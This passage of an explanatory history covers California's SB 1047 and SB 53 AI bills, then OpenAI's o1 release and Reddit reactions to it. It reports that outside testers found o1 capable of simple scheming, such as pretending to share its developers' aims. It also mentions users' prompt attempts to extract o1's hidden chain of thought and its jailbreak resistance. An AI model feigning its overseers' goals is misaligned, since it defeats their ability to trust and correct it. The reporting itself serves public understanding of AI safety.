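Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law promises the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI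 argued that the federal government should make rules of this kind.

The bill became milder as it moved through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a March version that would have set up a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August. These replaced the planned regulator with a nine-member board inside an existing agency, removed the threat of perjury charges over safety statements, and required "reasonable care" from developers instead of the "reasonable assurance" in an earlier draft. They also limited fines for violations that had not yet caused harm and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and afterwards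 judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

It is unclear how users of r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/ControlProblem divided over SB 1047. AI News' recap for 10 and 11 June does include objections to the bill from the Discord server of LM Studio, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. Users there feared that the bill would concentrate AI development in a few corporations and make the creators of a model liable for it indefinitely.

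The second fear had some basis in the text, even after the August amendments. A developer's duty of care extended to copies of its model and to cheaper fine-tuned versions made by other people. This was awkward for a company such as Meta, which lets anyone download its models and can't control how they use them. But the duty to shut a model down covered only copies the developer controlled, and the bill excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Hobbyists who fine-tuned a model at home spent far less than the bill's $10 million threshold. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too few for the bill to cover it. People who ran open models mainly worried that Meta might stop releasing new ones.

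The dispute also partly tested the regulatory-capture charge that r/singularity users had heard in May, that OpenAI wanted strict rules to shut out smaller rivals. OpenAI opposed the bill, which would have been an odd way to shut them out because it imposed costs only on very expensive models. A suspicious reader could reply that the company wanted federal rules because it expected more influence over them. Supporters of the bill argued that because developers were themselves warning of catastrophe, they ought to accept a legal duty to take care and pay if they failed.

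### The veto and the size threshold

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* gives the Senate vote as 32 to 1, but that was the result in May for an earlier, stricter version, which had more support.

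Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He argued that it would miss small models in risky settings, hold large ones to strict standards even for basic functions, and might give the public a false sense of security. Longterm Wiki says he preferred federal regulation, but in his veto message he accepted that California might have to act alone, provided that it relied on evidence.

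Newsom's point about risky settings is weaker than it looks, because the bill dealt with mass casualties, not with uses such as software that screens job applicants. His doubt about size has held up better. Kaplan's disclosure means that the bill would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world.

The legislature had addressed part of the problem by requiring a state agency to revise the computing threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations until then, so no revision could have applied to a model released in 2026. The agency also could not change the $100 million minimum training cost, which rose only with inflation. If a company had learned to train a dangerous model for $60 million, the bill would not have covered it at any computing threshold. This gap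 would have widened as chips got cheaper and $100 million bought more operations each year.

Even so, the bill might have covered the models that mattered most. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figures bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's figures covered only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Fable used about three times that. If he is right, the bill would have covered Anthropic's strongest models but not its cheaper ones, roughly as the drafters intended.

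Regulators have reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold. Epoch AI projected how many models would pass various thresholds and concluded that any threshold will eventually cover a large number of models unless governments keep raising it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. The AI companies have begun to discuss a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company commit not to pass agreed levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

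On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It drops SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. It also replaces the $100 million training-cost threshold with one based on company revenue, but keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for defining a frontier model.

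Anthropic supported SB 53 and called that number a starting point. Since June 2026 it has urged regulators to use 10^25 for large developers, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. SB 53 gives no agency the power to make that change. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to vote on them.

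## OpenAI's o1 and its Reddit question session, September and October 2024

On 12 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. People on AI forums had been speculating about it for weeks under the name Strawberry.

### The Strawberry rumours

Reuters had reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry, and in early August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries with the caption "i love summer in the garden". According to DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?*, a partly satirical X account then hinted that OpenAI had reached "level two", the company's term for AI that can reason. When the account asked how people felt, Altman replied "amazing tbh". Herrman (2024), in *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad*, quoted an anonymous X account that went further that month,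 writing "You're about to taste agi" and "the singularity isn't coming. it's here".

Herrman and DailyAI both wrote that the speculation spread to Reddit. No Reddit thread from those weeks has turned up, so it is unknown how many r/singularity users took the promises seriously.

### How o1 works and what it scored

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Users could get older models to produce one by asking them to think step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way by default. Broadly, the model attempts a problem, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to a good result more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working.

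The model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with more computing power, whether used in training or in answering. OpenAI plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor, so further gains soon require far more of it. But the company now had a way to improve its models besides more pretraining.

OpenAI's headline results were for the full o1, which the public could not yet use. Users got o1-preview, which was much weaker at mathematics and programming.

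| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| AIME 2024, an exam for top US high-school mathematicians, one attempt per problem | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions, one attempt per question | 51% | 73% | 77% |

The full model's AIME score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when it used a scoring program to rank 1,000 attempts. On GPQA, o1 outscored the PhD holders OpenAI recruited for comparison, though the company warned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects". Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

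OpenAI (2024) reported in the system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that o1 resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o. It also reported that outside testers had found o1 capable of simple scheming, such as pretending to share its developers' aims.

### The first days on Reddit

The evidence for Reddit's reaction again comes from AINews recaps, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was writing by this time. The recaps combine r/OpenAI and r/singularity with four other subreddits and give no vote counts for this group, so reactions can't be traced to a particular forum. They still leave out r/ControlProblem, and no thread about o1 from that forum has been found. They give the most detail on r/LocalLlama, a subreddit for people who run AI models on their own computers. Its members tend to favour open models, so they are likely to criticise anything OpenAI keeps secret.

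These recaps contain some bad mistakes. AINews' *Learnings from o1 AMA* (2024), which covers 12 and 13 September, confuses o1 with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. AINews' *a quiet weekend* (2024), which runs to 16 September, describes a user's small home-made test in which o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored nearly the same. The recap concludes that o1-preview might be an adapted version of Llama and that OpenAI and Meta might have collaborated. A second summary of the same thread, further down the issue, leaves this out, so the idea probably came from the language model that wrote the recap rather than the user.

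The first recap for the group that includes r/OpenAI and r/singularity describes interest in o1's reasoning and doubts about how much it had improved. In one item, an OpenAI researcher called o1 a new way of scaling AI and suggested that pretraining was no longer the bottleneck. Over the weekend, users shared video games and animations made with o1, and a claim that its IQ had risen by 30 points to 120, above 90% of people. AINews traced the IQ figure to a custom quiz. Even a standard IQ test would be a poor measure of o1, because its scoring is designed for humans. Another post discussed an OpenAI roadmap in which models would soon reason at PhD level and act as agents.

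A few days later, a post discussed a former OpenAI researcher's view that people and AI were now two species of roughly equal intelligence. This is the nearest thing to a claim that human-level AI had arrived. The recap in AINews' *o1 destroys Lmsys Arena, Qwen 2.5, Kyutai Moshi release* (2024) reports that the post started a discussion, but not whether anyone agreed. Users also continued to worry about work. They debated what the new models meant for software developers, and one post shared a report that AI would affect 60 million US and Mexican jobs within a year.

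Some of the disappointment may have come from confusing the two versions of o1. The launch thread on r/LocalLlama had 641 points and 248 comments when AINews summarised it, and the summary gives o1's score on the mathematics exam as 83%. That was the full model's score from 64 attempts, and the preview scored 57% by the same method. Some commenters doubted that the results would carry over to real use, which was reasonable for the preview, the version they could try.

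Users of r/LocalLlama also asked why language models that could solve hard science problems did badly on English exams. Another thread there, with 108 points, took its title from Altman's admission that o1 was "still flawed, still limited" and seemed more impressive on first use than later.

ChatGPT subscribers could at first send o1-preview only 30 messages a week. OpenAI soon raised this to 50, and raised the limit for o1-mini, a cheaper version, from 50 a week to 50 a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI boosts usage limits for o1 AI model*. No r/OpenAI thread complaining about the weekly limit has been found. On r/LocalLlama, the user who compared o1-preview with Llama complained about tight limits and about paying for reasoning text that OpenAI didn't show. Testing o1-preview had cost about 52 times as much as testing Llama.

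### The hidden chain of thought

OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. The company argued that the full text might one day reveal a model's intention to manipulate someone, but only if OpenAI did not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Unfiltered reasoning could contain things OpenAI did not want to show users, so the company hid it. OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason.

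Commenters in the r/LocalLlama launch thread called OpenAI "ClosedAI" and complained about the loss of transparency. Commenters in a smaller thread said OpenAI was hiding the reasoning to stay ahead of competitors, which OpenAI had admitted. The critics could have made the better argument that OpenAI's safety case was a reason not to tidy up the reasoning, but not a reason to keep independent researchers from reading it.

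Some users tried to extract the hidden text with clever prompts. In a thread about one such method, they reported emails from OpenAI warning them to stop or lose access to o1, and AINews noted that fewer people were trying as a result. Others tried to copy o1's method. A post about g1, an imitation of o1 built on Llama, got 260 points, and commenters argued over whether prompts could reproduce o1's abilities without its reinforcement learning. The newsletter's editors doubted they could, and wrote that o1's training contained real advances "that no amount of dataset futzing will match up to".

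A thread from the following week was more relevant to safety. A user asked why o1 reasoned in words when reasoning in the model's internal numbers might be more efficient. Commenters replied that people can follow text but wouldn't be able to interpret the numbers. OpenAI made a similar argument for monitoring the chain of thought, which users of the forum had just been attacking the company for hiding.

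### Whether anyone noticed the safety findings

The Reddit sections of the recaps for 12 to 16 September don't mention the finding that o1 could scheme. This is only weak evidence that users ignored it, but the summary of the r/LocalLlama launch thread does mention another safety result, a fourfold improvement in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). That roughly matches OpenAI's results on a test where GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84. Some commenters objected to the improvement as more censorship.

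The only recorded reaction to o1's safety results outside r/ControlProblem is a complaint on r/LocalLlama that the model had become too safe. Many people there want models without restrictions, and the complaint doesn't establish what users of r/OpenAI or r/singularity thought.

### The question session of 31 October

An AMA ("ask me anything") is a Reddit thread in which guests answer users' questions. OpenAI held one on 31 October with Altman, product chief Kevin Weil, research head Mark Chen, engineering head Srinivas Narayanan and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It took place on r/ChatGPT, a forum for the chatbot's users that is not one of the three subreddits. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* shows the thread under that name, and Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman had an AMA on Reddit* (2024), a copy of a Mashable report, names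 the same forum. A link in *Reddit AMA with OpenAI’s Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan* shows that OpenAI used r/OpenAI for a later session in January 2025.

Altman said OpenAI believed AGI was "achievable with current hardware". Windows Central contrasted this with his reported wish for $7 trillion and 36 new chip factories. The two are compatible if he meant that existing kinds of chip would be enough in much larger numbers. When someone asked whether AGI needed a scientific breakthrough in the design of neural networks, Chen asked in reply whether it would count if an existing language model proposed the breakthrough.

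OpenAI would not release GPT-5 that year. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* reported Altman's explanation that OpenAI was prioritizing o1 and its successors and faced hard decisions about how to divide its computing power. Weil said Sora was delayed because the model needed more work, OpenAI had to get "safety/impersonation/other things right", and it needed more computing power. Altman had been on Reddit's board and held a stake in Reddit worth almost $1.5 billion.

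The fullest record of the session is Martin's Japanese blog post *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ*, which collects about 60 answered questions. Only one, about Sora's delay, mentions safety by name. None is about alignment, the Superalignment team, o1's scheming or SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a month before. Users may well have asked about these things, but the list contains only the questions that the executives chose to answer. It is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to discuss than of what worried Reddit users.

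One user asked how the executives were coping with so many senior people leaving, and how close AGI was. Narayanan answered only the first question, saying the company was sad to lose colleagues but had many talented new ones, "and we keep shipping which is really important". His answer would not have reassured anyone who agreed with Leike's complaint in May that safety had taken second place to products.

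Another user asked, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Altman replied "the transcendent future", then praised Sutskever as an early champion of some of the ideas that became o1. This slightly supports the theory that Sutskever had seen early work on reasoning before the board dismissed Altman, though Altman was not a neutral source. It doesn't show that the work frightened Sutskever.

A five-part question asked Altman which effects of AI on society kept him awake at night, and asked Pachocki what stood in the way of AGI. Only Narayanan replied, about the design of ChatGPT's voice feature. Martin's list contains no answers from Pachocki. Weil sent a flexed-arm emoji to a user who wrote "No questions. Just ACCELERATE!"

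Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA* reports another exchange on risk, in which a user asked how OpenAI weighed openness against the dangers of making advanced AI widely available, and whether powerful models would inevitably reach bad actors. OpenAI replied that it could more easily reach the "safety threshold" it wanted by selling access to a service, though it hoped to release more open models in future. It did not address the question about bad actors. According to a user's summary in *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), OpenAI also promised to comply with European rules and hoped they would become more sensible.

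### How the September disagreement turned out

The sceptics were right that o1-preview was far from AGI. ARC Prize published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) the day after the release, under the words "AGI remains unsolved". o1-preview scored 21% on ARC Prize's puzzles, which are meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The record was 46%.

The improvement was also uneven in independent tests. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* gives the model 82% on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, against 51% for GPT-4o. But it lists o1-preview at 50% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as GPT-4o and slightly below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had reported 73% on that test. The reason for the gap is unclear, though different test settings could explain some of it. A user who found o1-preview brilliant at mathematics and another who found it ordinary elsewhere could both have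 been right.

The enthusiasts were right about o1's method, reinforcement learning on reasoning. o1-preview ranked 2nd of 71 models on Epoch AI's combined index at its release, and by May 2026 it had fallen to 151st of 247. By then the best GPQA score had reached 97%. METR measures the longest task a model can complete about half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. o1-preview's limit was 20 minutes, twice GPT-4o's. By May 2026 the best model's was 17 hours and 25 minutes, about 50 times as long. Better data and more computing power also contributed to these gains.

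Altman's "bold prediction for 2025" in the October session was that OpenAI would "saturate all the benchmarks", meaning that its models would score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. He was not far wrong about the tests that Reddit was arguing about that September. By May 2026, the best scores on all six percentage-scored tests that Epoch AI lists for o1-preview were between 93% and 100%. However, Epoch's table doesn't date those scores or credit them to OpenAI, and tests that o1-preview could take in 2024 are old by now.
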